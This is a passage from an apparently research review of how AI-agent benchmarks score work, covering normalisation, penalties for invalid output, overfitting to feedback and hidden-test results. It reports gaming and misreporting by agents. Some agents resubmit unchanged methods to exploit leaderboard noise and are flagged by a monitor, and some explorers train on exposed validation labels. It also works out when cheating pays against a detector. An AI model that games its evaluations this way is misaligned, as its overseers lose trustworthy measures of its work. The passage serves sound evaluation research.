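The last column cannot contain negative values because Chen and colleagues score the best result so far, starting from the initial data. Where they know the best possible result, they replace the exponential part with a straight line from 0.6 at the reference to 1 at the optimum.

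The final score is 70% the average of this quantity over the whole run and 30% its value at the end. An agent that matches the reference on its first evaluation scores 0.60, while one that does so only on the last of 100 scores 0.18. The reference optimiser scores below 0.6 because it needs time to reach its final result. It scored 0.432 on the database task of the five-task leaderboard, so GPT-6 Astra's 0.501 on that task was better than the reference optimiser's score, despite being below 0.6.

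On that leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.591 to 0.584. DeepSeek's model is well ahead on the molecular-design task, and giving that task about 22% more weight would tie them. A different reference can easily change a task's weight by that much.

A logarithmic scale does the opposite of an exponential tail and pays more for the last improvements than for the first. On some of its 26 engineering tasks, *OWE-Bench* (2026) calculates p, the fraction of the distance from the baseline to a performance bound that the agent has covered, and sets

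reward = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln 20

Each halving of the remaining distance to the bound adds 0.23 to the reward. Going from 0 to 50% therefore adds as much as going from 90% to 95%, where the reward reaches 1. This makes sense if every halving is about equally hard. The grader must measure performance near the bound very precisely, because small differences there change the score a lot. The formula is undefined for work that reaches or passes the bound, which could happen if the organisers had estimated the bound too low.

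A score of 100% in *OWE-Bench* also means different things on different tasks. The ceiling may be an exact answer, an engineering bound, the best known result plus a margin, the performance of a reference solution, or a target that the task's authors chose. An agent cannot beat an exact answer but may well beat a target chosen by the task's authors. An average over such tasks measures progress towards the organisers' ceilings, some of which are much harder to reach than others.

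### Work that falls below the baseline

The *OWE-Bench* leaderboard gives 0% to any program below the baseline, so a slightly worse program ties with a useless one. *OWE-Bench* uses the raw development reward to select among solutions, because programs tied at 0% can differ in quality. *IWIBench* (2026), which has models edit another model's weights to change its behaviour, also counts a negative gain as zero, but publishes the signed changes alongside. It multiplies the gain by the share of previously correct control answers that remain correct after the edit. An edit that produces no gain therefore scores zero whether it preserves all of those answers or breaks them all.

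A lower limit of −1 hides fewer differences between harmful results, but it still hides some. GLM-5.1, Kimi-2.6 and GLM-4.7 all averaged exactly −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks in Huai and colleagues' main results, so each must have been at or near the limit on both tasks, and readers cannot tell from the normalised scores which model did the most harm. Doing harm can still lower a model's overall score considerably. If GLM-4.7 had matched the baseline on those two tasks, its overall score would have risen from 0.112 to about 0.179, just above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.175.

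### Scaling within the field of competitors

Organisers without a reference solution can use the competitors themselves. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, compared ten models on four Kaggle-style competitions with tabular data. In each competition and time limit, the best model gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion to their raw scores. Every agent's score then depends on who else took part, and a newcomer can change the order of agents already on the leaderboard. In this invented example, D joins a field of three:

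| | Task 1, raw | Task 2, raw | Mean without D | Mean with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.20 | | 0.13 |

B leads until D is added. D does so badly on task 2 that the range of scores there widens from 0.10 to 0.50, so B's advantage over A on that task counts for much less after rescaling. A then moves ahead because of its advantage on task 1. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore enter a deliberately bad agent.

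Pinchuk's data show how much one weak competitor can raise other models' normalised scores. In a competition to predict which bank customers will leave, the best model scored 0.928 with the longest time limit and one of the weakest scored 0.813. A model at 0.920 would get a normalised score of at least 0.93 in that field. If every model below it dropped out, it would get 0. Pinchuk states that the scores are relative to the field. They can describe one fixed group of models but are unsuitable for a leaderboard that keeps accepting entries.

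Using the best result in the field as the reference has a similar effect, even when the baseline stays fixed. Liu and colleagues tried this on their program-speedup results and note that it changes the meaning of the score, because the reference is then the best tested agent's result rather than an expert's solution. No agent can score above 1 under this rule, so one that sets a new record still gets 1, while every other agent's score on that task falls.

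### When a risky submission pays

Scores for malformed output affect how much risk an agent should take. Suppose a safe submission would score b. A riskier version would score g, which is higher, but it works only with probability p and otherwise produces malformed output, which scores m. The risky version has an expected score of p·g + (1 − p)·m. It beats the safe one when

p > (b − m) / (g − m)

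With b = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the threshold is 0.625 if malformed output scores 0. If it scores −1, the threshold rises to 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. The table below includes a second example, in which an agent close to the baseline considers a small improvement.

| Score for malformed output | Threshold for b = 0.5, g = 0.8 | Threshold for b = 0.05, g = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
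| 0 | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| Left out of the average | any chance | any chance |

A penalty of −1 affects the small improvement much more, because the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose. The opposite problem arises when a rule gives 0 both to malformed output and to anything at or below the baseline. An agent whose current version only matches the baseline then has b = m = 0, so the threshold is 0 and the agent should try anything with some chance of working.

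A sensible value for m depends on how much a failure harms the user. If the user would notice the broken file and keep the old program, the baseline's score is about right. A lower score is appropriate if the failure would waste a day of work or break something else.

The same formula applies to reward hacking, with p as the chance of escaping detection. Wang and colleagues have a second model inspect submitted code and give zero reward to any submission that breaks the rules. If that zero is on their normalised scale, a detected cheat scores the same as an agent that submits the starting solution unchanged, and better than one whose honest attempt made the solution worse. An agent that can score 0.1 honestly and 1 by cheating would raise its expected score by cheating whenever its chance of escaping detection exceeded 10%. If detected cheating scored −1, that chance would have to exceed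 55%.

### Many submissions weaken the penalty

These thresholds assume that one submission decides the result. If the leaderboard keeps the best of many, an agent can submit the safe version first and then try as many risky ones as the submission budget allows. Its score can't fall below b, so the penalty never applies, and any risky version with some chance of success is worth trying. (Keeping the best also inflates the score through luck.)

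Even without a safe version, the penalty quickly becomes negligible as the number of submissions grows. It matters only if all k submissions are malformed, which has probability (1 − p)^k if they fail independently, where p is the chance that a submission is well formed. If a version works only 20% of the time, lowering the score for malformed output from 0 to −1 reduces the agent's expected result by 0.80 with one submission, by 0.11 with ten and by 0.01 with twenty. To make the penalty matter, an organiser has to apply it to every malformed submission or make the agent commit to one submission before scoring.

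Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a bad but valid proposal uses up one of the agent's evaluations. With 100 evaluations, this delay typically lowers the final score by less than 0.01, so the agent loses little by making bold proposals.

Huai and colleagues score only the last of five runs. An agent can still experiment in the first four, as long as it returns to the best settings for the fifth. This rule puts random search, one of the conventional methods they tested for comparison, at a disadvantage. Random search doesn't learn from its earlier attempts, so its fifth set of settings is no better on average than its first. Its overall score of −0.034 therefore shows how good a typical random choice was. It would probably have scored higher if the best of the five runs had counted.

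### Conventions for invalid output

**Leaving invalid runs out of the average** rewards any amount of risk, because the average includes the successes and omits the failures. It can also reward giving up. Suppose an agent averages 0.70 on nine tasks and could honestly score 0.50 on a tenth. Submitting that work would lower its average to 0.68, but submitting a broken file would keep it at 0.70.

Model rankings can change depending on whether invalid runs count as failures or are excluded. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how often agents match a human analyst's result when they analyse data under instructions from a simulated user. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 4% of all runs, the lowest rate of six models. Only 12% of its runs produced a valid file, so its success rate among valid runs was 33%, the fourth highest. With 25 tasks, that 33% seems to rest on a single success in three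 valid runs. Three other models tied at 40% of all runs, but counting only valid runs puts Gemini-2.5-Pro ahead of the other two because it had the most invalid runs. Li and colleagues publish both rates and name the best models by the rate over all runs.

Zhang and colleagues define the value of an unusable solution as zero, but they average results only over the tasks where an agent produced a valid one. They ran three agent harnesses with the same model on ten tasks. AIDE's average shortfall from the best known solutions was 64%, better than CodeAct's 69%. But AIDE had valid results on five tasks and CodeAct on six. If each missing result counts as a shortfall of 100%, as the definition implies, the averages become 82% for AIDE and 81% for CodeAct.

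Pinchuk scores each model by the median of its first five successful runs and includes only models that succeeded five times in every setting. A model that succeeds half the time can therefore get the same score as one that always succeeds, given enough reruns. Pinchuk reports success rates separately, so readers have to combine them with the scores themselves.

**Scoring invalid runs as zero.** *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a language for specifying benchmarks, records no score for an invalid output but counts it as zero in the average. This prevents invalid outputs from inflating the average by being left out, while still distinguishing an unreadable file from a readable one that was entirely wrong. A crash gets a third label. If the fault is in the benchmark's data, the run stops and the agent is not penalized.

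Organisers who give broken files a zero need to check what zero means on their scale. On a raw accuracy scale, it is the worst possible score. On a normalised scale, it usually equals the baseline, so a broken file ties with the untouched starting solution. On Zhang and colleagues' relative scale, where agents lose points for falling short of the best known solution, a zero would mean matching that solution.

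**Scoring invalid runs below the baseline.** *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* gives −1 for a missing or unreadable result. This penalty combines badly with its rule for narrow spans, which caps the score at 0.10. An agent that can safely match the baseline should try for full marks on an ordinary task if its chance of success exceeds 50%. On a narrow task, it should do so only if its chance exceeds 91%, because success earns so little and the penalty for an invalid result is just as large.

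**Letting the agent repair invalid proposals.** Chen and colleagues check each proposal before evaluating it and return invalid ones for revision without counting them against the submission budget. If a run ends early, its best result so far counts for the remaining evaluations. Allowing revisions separates the quality of the agent's ideas from its ability to follow a format, which suits a benchmark about optimisation. It also removes any reason for the agent to get the format right the first time. On tasks such as chip layout, where meeting physical constraints is part of the problem, the agent may also learn from the checks which layouts are legal.

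An organiser could instead repair the file for the agent, for example by removing an extra column. That requires guessing what the agent meant, and a generous guess could make the submission better than it was. Daniel and colleagues allow no repairs and treat an extra field as invalid.

### From incentives to behaviour

The weights, reversals and thresholds above are arithmetic results. They show which agent ranks first under a rule and which choice would score best for an agent that knew its chances of success. Rules that leave out failures will favour agents that take more risks, even if no agent knows the rule. A developer who tries several harnesses and keeps the highest-scoring one may also unintentionally end up with a riskier agent.

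Whether an agent changes its behaviour in response to a penalty has to be tested empirically. To do so, the agent would have to know the rule, estimate its chance of producing a valid file and act on that estimate. Huai and colleagues found that some agents discarded earlier gains in later runs, which lowers their score when only the last run counts. So agents don't reliably make the choice that the rule rewards, although this finding alone doesn't show whether they misunderstood the rule or misjudged their results.

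Training could teach the response directly, but only if the penalty affects the calculation that updates the model. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to design analogue circuits, sets the reward at −0.1 when a design yields no usable measurement. One version of its training method doesn't use that number when calculating how much better or worse each design was than its alternatives, so changing it to −1 would make no difference there.

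Researchers could measure how finished agents respond to penalties by giving the same agents the same tasks, varying the stated penalty, and counting the malformed files and risky attempts.

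## Experiments that vary the feedback agents receive

Researchers have given the same agents the same tasks, varied the feedback the grader returned, and scored the finished work on data not used for that feedback.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) reports the most direct of these experiments. In theory, an agent that reacts to its scores can overfit a lot, yet studies of heavily used benchmarks have found little overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suspected that this is because successful machine-learning methods have short descriptions. If a competent colleague could rebuild a result from one line of shorthand, that line can't contain much about the particular examples in the validation set, even if the agent saw hundreds of scores before finding the method.

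### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

They tested this on eight tasks, each with a hidden set as large as its validation set:

| Task | Measure | Validation items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict income from census data (Folktables) | accuracy | 50,000 |
| Classify synthetic gene-expression data | accuracy | 20,000 |
| Judge the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | accuracy | 20,000 |
| Sort small photos into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | accuracy | 5,000 |
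| Sort photos into 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | accuracy | 25,000 |
| Train an image generator (CIFAR-100) | squared error | 5,000 |
| Predict which of two replies people prefer (HH-RLHF) | log loss | 5,000 |
| Predict the next piece of text (WikiText-103) | bits per byte | 5 million tokens |

Three agents, all instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus, work on each task in turn. The explorer receives the training data and some starter code. It edits the code, trains a model, gets a validation score and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation examples are outside its workspace, so it can learn about them only from the scores. Each model that sets a new best score becomes a checkpoint.

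The compressor reads the explorer's logs and code, then writes a prompt describing the method behind a checkpoint in at most 32 or 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). One prompt for CIFAR-10 names little more than a standard type of network, its layer sizes and the training settings. The reproducer is a fresh agent that gets only the prompt and the training data. Anything the explorer learned from the validation set can reach the reproducer only through those few tokens.

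With prompts limited to 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score on 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Raising the limit to 64 tokens did not change the count. When Bertran and colleagues shortened the prompt further on WikiText, performance did not drop at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8.

The 5% margin is generous on some tasks. Reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 79.2% on the census task and 91.1% on the sentiment task, while the best models in a later part of the study reached about 82% and 94%, so an empty prompt would probably have passed on both. The gene-expression task is more convincing because an empty prompt gave only 61.8%, compared with about 75% for the best model.

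The prompts also don't give a useful guarantee by themselves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the union bound allows an error of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 validation items. Real prompts come from a far smaller set of sensible ones, but nobody has worked out how to count those.

The strongest evidence may be that the explorer's validation and hidden scores rose together on all eight tasks, with no visible overfitting from score feedback alone.

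### One bit per submission

In the second experiment, the explorer no longer saw its scores. It worked under a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder:

1. Before the run, the organiser fixes the submission budget, here 50, and the number of improvements allowed, here 7.
2. The explorer submits a model, and the grader computes its validation score.
3. If this beats the best score so far, the grader stores the model and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "did not improve".
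4. The run ends after 50 submissions or the seventh improvement, and the stored model is the result.

Unlike the original Ladder, this version counts any gain, however small, and never shows a number.

The error bound again comes from counting histories. Once we fix the training data and the explorer's random choices, its behaviour depends only on the replies. The first reply is always "improved", since there is nothing to beat. To identify the model behind the j-th improvement, it is enough to know which of the other 49 submissions produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a margin of

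ε_j = √( ln(2·N_j / δ_j) / (2n) )

where N_j is the number of ways to choose j − 1 submissions out of 49, n is the number of validation items, and δ_j is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. Splitting a total of 5% equally over seven improvements makes δ_j = 0.05/7. With 5,000 items, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 |
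| Second | 49 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, provided the organiser set both limits beforehand. If the explorer had seen exact scores, the same calculation would give a margin of about 20 points after 50 submissions.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, an accuracy near 50%. Scores vary less when accuracy is high, so Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter interval for the five classification tasks. On CIFAR-10, where the final model was about 94% accurate, this narrows the interval from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The differences between validation and hidden scores were at most 1.9 points on these tasks, and all fell inside the intervals.

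On all eight tasks, the one-bit explorers matched or slightly beat the explorers that received full scores, as measured on the hidden data. With three runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small difference but probably not a large drop in performance.

The agents probably had little use for the exact scores. Their instructions were to keep a change if the score improved and undo it otherwise, so they only needed to know whether it had improved. An agent that fits a curve to its past scores, or tries to judge whether a small gain is noise, might do worse without the exact scores.

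### When agents could read the validation set

If short prompts transmit only real improvements, gains that depend on particular validation examples should disappear when a reproducer tries to rebuild them. Bertran and colleagues tested this by making overfitting easy. They told explorers that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy and let them read the validation examples and labels. They also shrank the validation set on several tasks (to 200 images from 5,000 for CIFAR-10) and added wrong labels on two.

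The explorers responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, so the test had a false alarm rate of about 9%.

This is a good result for the detection method, but the overfitting it caught was crude. Training on the answers is closer to the reward hacking that other researchers invite with planted shortcuts than to ordinary tuning. The test also changed the instructions, the access and often the data together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Many of the 102 checkpoints come from the same few runs, so 38 out of 38 is weaker evidence than 38 independent catches would be.

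The study used only one model family. An explorer and a reproducer with the same background knowledge can communicate in very few tokens, and a reproducer from another family might need more. The model may also have memorised parts of these public datasets during pre-training, which would have given it information about the validation set that neither the short prompt nor the one-bit reply could limit. The explorers' improvement over many rounds and the drop in performance when prompts became very short both count against this. Bertran and colleagues accept that these findings don't rule out memorisation, and suggest repeating the work on data collected after the model's training ended.

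### The selection gap on MLE-bench

Agents on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, seem to have a much bigger problem. The benchmark never shows them a hidden score, so they usually set aside some of the training data, score their own attempts on it, and submit the version that did best. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* that choosing the version with the best hidden score instead would raise medal rates, the share of runs that earn at least a bronze medal, by 9 to 13 percentage points.

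The best agent design that Toledo and colleagues found raised the medal rate on an easier subset of the benchmark by about 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%. Choosing better among finished attempts could have raised it by as much.

The gap overstates the agents' mistakes, though, because the oracle's score is partly luck. Even among 50 equally good submissions, the highest hidden score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average by chance, and no selection rule could identify that submission without using the hidden scores.

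*OWE-Bench* collected submissions and intermediate versions from 576 runs on two engineering tasks and scored them all on hidden cases. The best version in hindsight beat the final submission by 0.028 on the reward scale, but on one of the two tasks about half of that gain was grading noise. Picking the version with the best development score, which agents could see, changed the hidden result by −0.0008, effectively zero, so the visible score could not be used to identify the better versions.

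Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the gap again with newer models, using the percentage of human entries that an agent beats as its percentile score. When an agent made independent attempts over 24 hours, the attempt with the best self-reported score fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle's choice. The gap was 1.9 points when the agent worked in one continuous session. They think the single session helped because the agent kept reusing the same validation code, which made its scores comparable across attempts.

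Their experiment with several agents points the same way. On 14 tasks, they compared one long session with three parallel ones, with and without a tool for sending messages:

| Set-up | Agent's choice, percentile | Oracle's choice, percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Three agents | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Three agents with messages | 58.9 | 68.6 |

The three communicating agents produced work about as good as the single agent's, judging by the oracle's choice, but they were worse at selecting from it. The confidence intervals for the agents' own choices overlap slightly, so the drop in selection quality might be smaller than it looks.

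### AIRA2's diagnosis

Earlier work had attributed the gap to overfitting, partly because results got worse as agents searched for longer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise instead. An agent that draws a new random split for each attempt will sometimes draw an easy one, and a mediocre model then gets the best score so far. Errors in the agent's own scoring code can have the same effect.

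One example comes from a competition to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on such a score keeps that model as its best from then on.

To test their explanation, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an agent called AIRA2, which runs many attempts in parallel and breeds new ones from the best, and changed how it gets its scores:

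1. The organisers split the labelled data once, and every attempt uses the same split. The agents may train on 80% of it.
2. A separate program scores each attempt on another 10%. The agents see the score but never the labels.
3. When the search is over, the program picks the final submission by its score on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

This procedure is called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 with this procedure reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. When the agents used their own splits and reported their own scores, it reached 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of searching brought no improvement. These figures, from the paper's results table, imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The gains are large by either account, even though AIRA2 gave up a fifth of its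 training data.

The procedure also allows a direct check for overfitting. Choosing the final submission by its score on the 10% that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing by the unused 10%, and hidden scores kept rising. If the search had overfitted to the 10% that guided it, choosing by that score should have worked badly, and worse as the search went on. An oracle choosing the final submission would still have done about 4 points better after 24 hours.

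In this comparison, overfitting to the search data looks unimportant. It is less clear which part of the procedure produced most of the gain, because the test without it removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate final choice all at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing time.

### Why the two sets of results differ

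The MLE-bench studies partly measure something different from Bertran and colleagues, who compare a chosen model's validation score with its hidden score. The MLE-bench studies compare the chosen model with the best one available, and an agent can fall short of that model without overfitting. Medals and percentiles may also magnify small differences, since a fraction of a point can change an agent's rank by many places on a crowded leaderboard.

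Sample size matters too. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items on every task. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points with 5,000 items and 2.1 points with 200.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment with a much smaller sample. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It tried 34 methods and could see its average error on six models. That error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is a small test, but the gap between the visible and hidden errors is a clear sign of overfitting. The small sample may not be the only cause, because this agent also had the six models' results, whereas the explorers in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues never had the validation examples.

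Changing the split also adds noise to comparisons between models. Suppose two models are each about 90% accurate and the agent scores them on 1,000 items. If it uses a different random set for each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If it uses the same set and exactly one model is right on 4% of the items, the standard error is about 0.6 points, because most of the sampling noise cancels. Bertran and colleagues always used the same set.

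The researchers also computed every score outside the agent's workspace, so a bug in the agent's code couldn't produce a perfect score. This probably matters a lot on MLE-bench, where one false perfect score can ruin the rest of a run.

 

The effect of a long search depends on how reliable the grader is, so search length alone explains less than it seems to. MLE-bench runs last a day or more, but on the heavier tasks an agent that runs one experiment at a time may test only 1 to 20 candidates a day. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, explorers ran for up to several hundred rounds, and each training run on the six GPU tasks was limited to 5 to 10 minutes. Long searches do more harm when the score is noisy or faulty, because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad candidate to get the top score. With a large, fixed validation set and a reliable grader, hundreds of attempts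 did little harm.

Some drops between validation and test are harder to attribute to overfitting. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), agents repeatedly revise an AI system and check it on validation tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the best validation score on a set of command-line tasks, but it scored 13.5% on the matching test set, behind Kimi K3's 22.4%. Overfitting could produce such a reversal, but so could noise or a difference between the two sets of tasks, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

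None of these experiments changes only the number of validation items while keeping the agent, the task and the grader the same. The stress test on the eight tasks shrank some validation sets, but it also gave the agents access to them.

### Five agents and one leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They put several agents on one leaderboard and kept a hidden test for the end.

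For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, got its code approved by an automated reviewer, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The result went onto a shared leaderboard, and the code went into a forum where the other agents could build on it.

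The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples. They didn't know that another held-out benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

The evaluator took the geometric mean of normalised scores, with the untrained model at 0 and a perfect result at 1. A method therefore scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. This discourages an agent from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

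For all ten behaviours, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, the probability of ten wins out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The gains carried over even though this arrangement could, in theory, encourage overfitting, since the evaluator returned an exact score for every benchmark and the agents pooled what they learned.

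That comparison shows that part of each gain was real, but not how large that part was. The test is clean because only the visible leaderboard determined which method ranked first. For later tests on models up to 4.7 times larger, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores, so the held-out benchmark served as a validation set for that choice. They therefore also tested the chosen methods on simulated conversations, which were scored by another model and had not been used to choose the methods. There, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every behaviour.

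Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because the result did not generalise when the agents worked on only one. Sharing may also have helped. On flattery, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run. Messages between agents had the opposite effect on MLE-bench, perhaps because those agents each reported their own validation scores, while these five used the same evaluator.

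Luck still affected the leaderboard. The benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average, and the winner for each behaviour was the best of roughly 150 methods, so its visible score was probably too high. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, including 26 of these reruns, one of which reached the top three on its leaderboard.

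The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but it reported the result only as a pass or a fail, and agents got no credit for preserving more ability than the check required. With about 200 instruction-following prompts, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

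## Competition records: public scores against hidden tests

Competitions test the same question outside the laboratory, with entrants who have a real incentive to maximize the public score.

### Human entrants on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of such records. It covers 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Human entrants submitted predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples counted towards the public score. Kaggle usually splits the examples at random, so a public score much better than the hidden one is a sign of overfitting.

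Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores for all submissions, and then for the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst. For competitions scored by accuracy, they also calculated how often gaps at least as large as those observed would arise without overfitting. That probability depends heavily on the size of the test set. For a model that is 90% accurate, the gap between scores on 3,000 public and 7,000 private examples has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 209 examples on each side, the standard error is 2.9 points, and a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

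They found little or no overfitting in most competitions. The top submissions showed slightly more, but typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious fault. In a contest to decode brain recordings, the organisers had put some of the seven people's data in the public set and the rest in the private set, so the two sets differed systematically. Other outliers had tiny test sets, such as 400 public and 100 private examples.

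Large test sets are one likely reason the study found much less overfitting than the bounds on adaptive reuse allow. In the 32 of its 34 accuracy competitions with known test-set sizes, the median public set held 3,000 examples. Another likely reason is that entrants' models tend to make the same mistakes. Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work along these lines but don't test the explanation. They also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't settle that, because Kaggle limits submissions, so few if any entrants in the study worked without a limit.

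The study compared scores rather than rankings because noise alone can reshuffle a crowded leaderboard. That is a sound reason in a study of overfitting, but it makes the result less reassuring about who is best than about the scores themselves.

Later Kaggle data show a similar average gap, with some extreme exceptions. Bönisch and Losaria, who found that the gap was typically 5–10% of the public score range, describe a contest to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Sales had risen every June for years, so many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. In June 2016 sales didn't rise as expected. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the rankings, while some that hadn't adjusted their forecasts climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. In a stock-price contest run by the trading firm Optiver, the private score came from market data recorded after the deadline. Public scores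 became nearly perfect, but private scores barely improved. A brain-tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing.

In the first two cases, the private data came from a later period than the public data, so even a method that legitimately fit the public data could fail on the private data. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that such shifts are a bigger problem than reuse of the test set.

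The 5–10% figure is rough. It averages the size of the gaps regardless of direction, so entrants who did better on the private test count as discrepancies too. The calculation also divides by the range of public scores, so one very bad submission can make every gap look small. Bönisch and Losaria wrote their study for a hackathon and say it is not peer-reviewed.

### Eleven public questions

Records of competitions for AI agents are much sparser. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented one, held at a data science conference in late 2025. The agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a cooling unit its sensors could detect. Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track, teams changed the prompt used to generate a plan,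 and in the execution track they changed the code that carries out a plan. So people were still doing the tuning, but they were tuning an agent harness.

Of 149 registered teams, 24 got a public score above zero and 11 were ranked in both tracks. The public score was the percentage of 11 questions that the agent completed, so each question was worth 9.1 points. Teams never saw the questions, but after each submission they learned whether the agent had passed each one on six criteria. At the end, the organisers took each team's best public submission in each track and ran it on 11 new questions.

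The planning leaderboard soon hit a ceiling, with four teams tied at 72.7%, or 8 out of 11 questions. This is the score for completing every public question except the three about maintenance work orders. Agents failed two of those three in all of the more than 240 runs, and completed the third in fewer than 1%. On the hidden set, every run failed the same four questions, so the practical ceiling was 7 out of 11, or 63.6%. An entry with 8 on the public set could therefore expect to complete one fewer question on the hidden set, even if no other entry was better.

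Here are the entries whose strategies and scores Patel and colleagues list:

| Track | Main strategy | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starter template, essentially unchanged | 72.7 | 54.5 |
| Planning | Worked examples, sorting requests by type | 72.7 | 63.6 |
| Planning | Worked examples, repairing faulty plans | 72.7 | 54.5 |
| Planning | Repeated review and rewriting of the plan | 72.7 | 54.5 |
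| Planning | Instructions against hallucination | 71.4 | 45.5 |
| Execution | Unknown (incomplete code) | 72.7 | 45.5 |
| Execution | Scoring of responses, optional clean-up | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Execution | Keyword ranking and clean-up | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Execution | Second agent as a fallback | 45.5 | 63.6 |

Patel and colleagues treat a drop from the public score to the hidden score as overfitting. The worked-example entry that did best lost one question, while the review loop and another entry with worked examples each lost two. Patel and colleagues read too much into the table when they conclude that worked examples generalised best, while review loops and instructions against hallucination overfitted to the public questions.

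The starter template is the most informative row in the table. Its code wasn't available, but Patel and colleagues judged the entry equivalent to the template that every team received. It had hardly been tuned, yet it got two fewer questions right on the hidden test than on the public one. The hidden questions were probably harder for planning entries. If so, the same drop in other rows isn't evidence of overfitting. The template also tied for first place on the public test with an entry whose prompt was about twelve times as long.

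Luck matters a lot with so few questions. If an entry had passed each question at the average rate for all runs, the difference between its two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 questions, or 15 points. Most of the changes in the table are about that size or smaller.

The same caution applies to the entry with a fallback agent, which rose from 5 questions in public to 7 in private. Patel and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fallback agent could recover when the first agent failed on unfamiliar questions. But another team made the same rise, and chance would produce roughly two such rises among 13 execution entries.

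Across the 20 planning entries, the average score fell from 54.0% on the public test to 42.7% on the hidden test, but the ranking stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). Across the 13 execution entries, the average barely changed, from 54.5% to 53.2%, and the rank correlation was −0.13. Patel and colleagues say that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. But with only 13 entries, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.45, so public scores could still be moderately useful, although these results give no good reason to rely on them.

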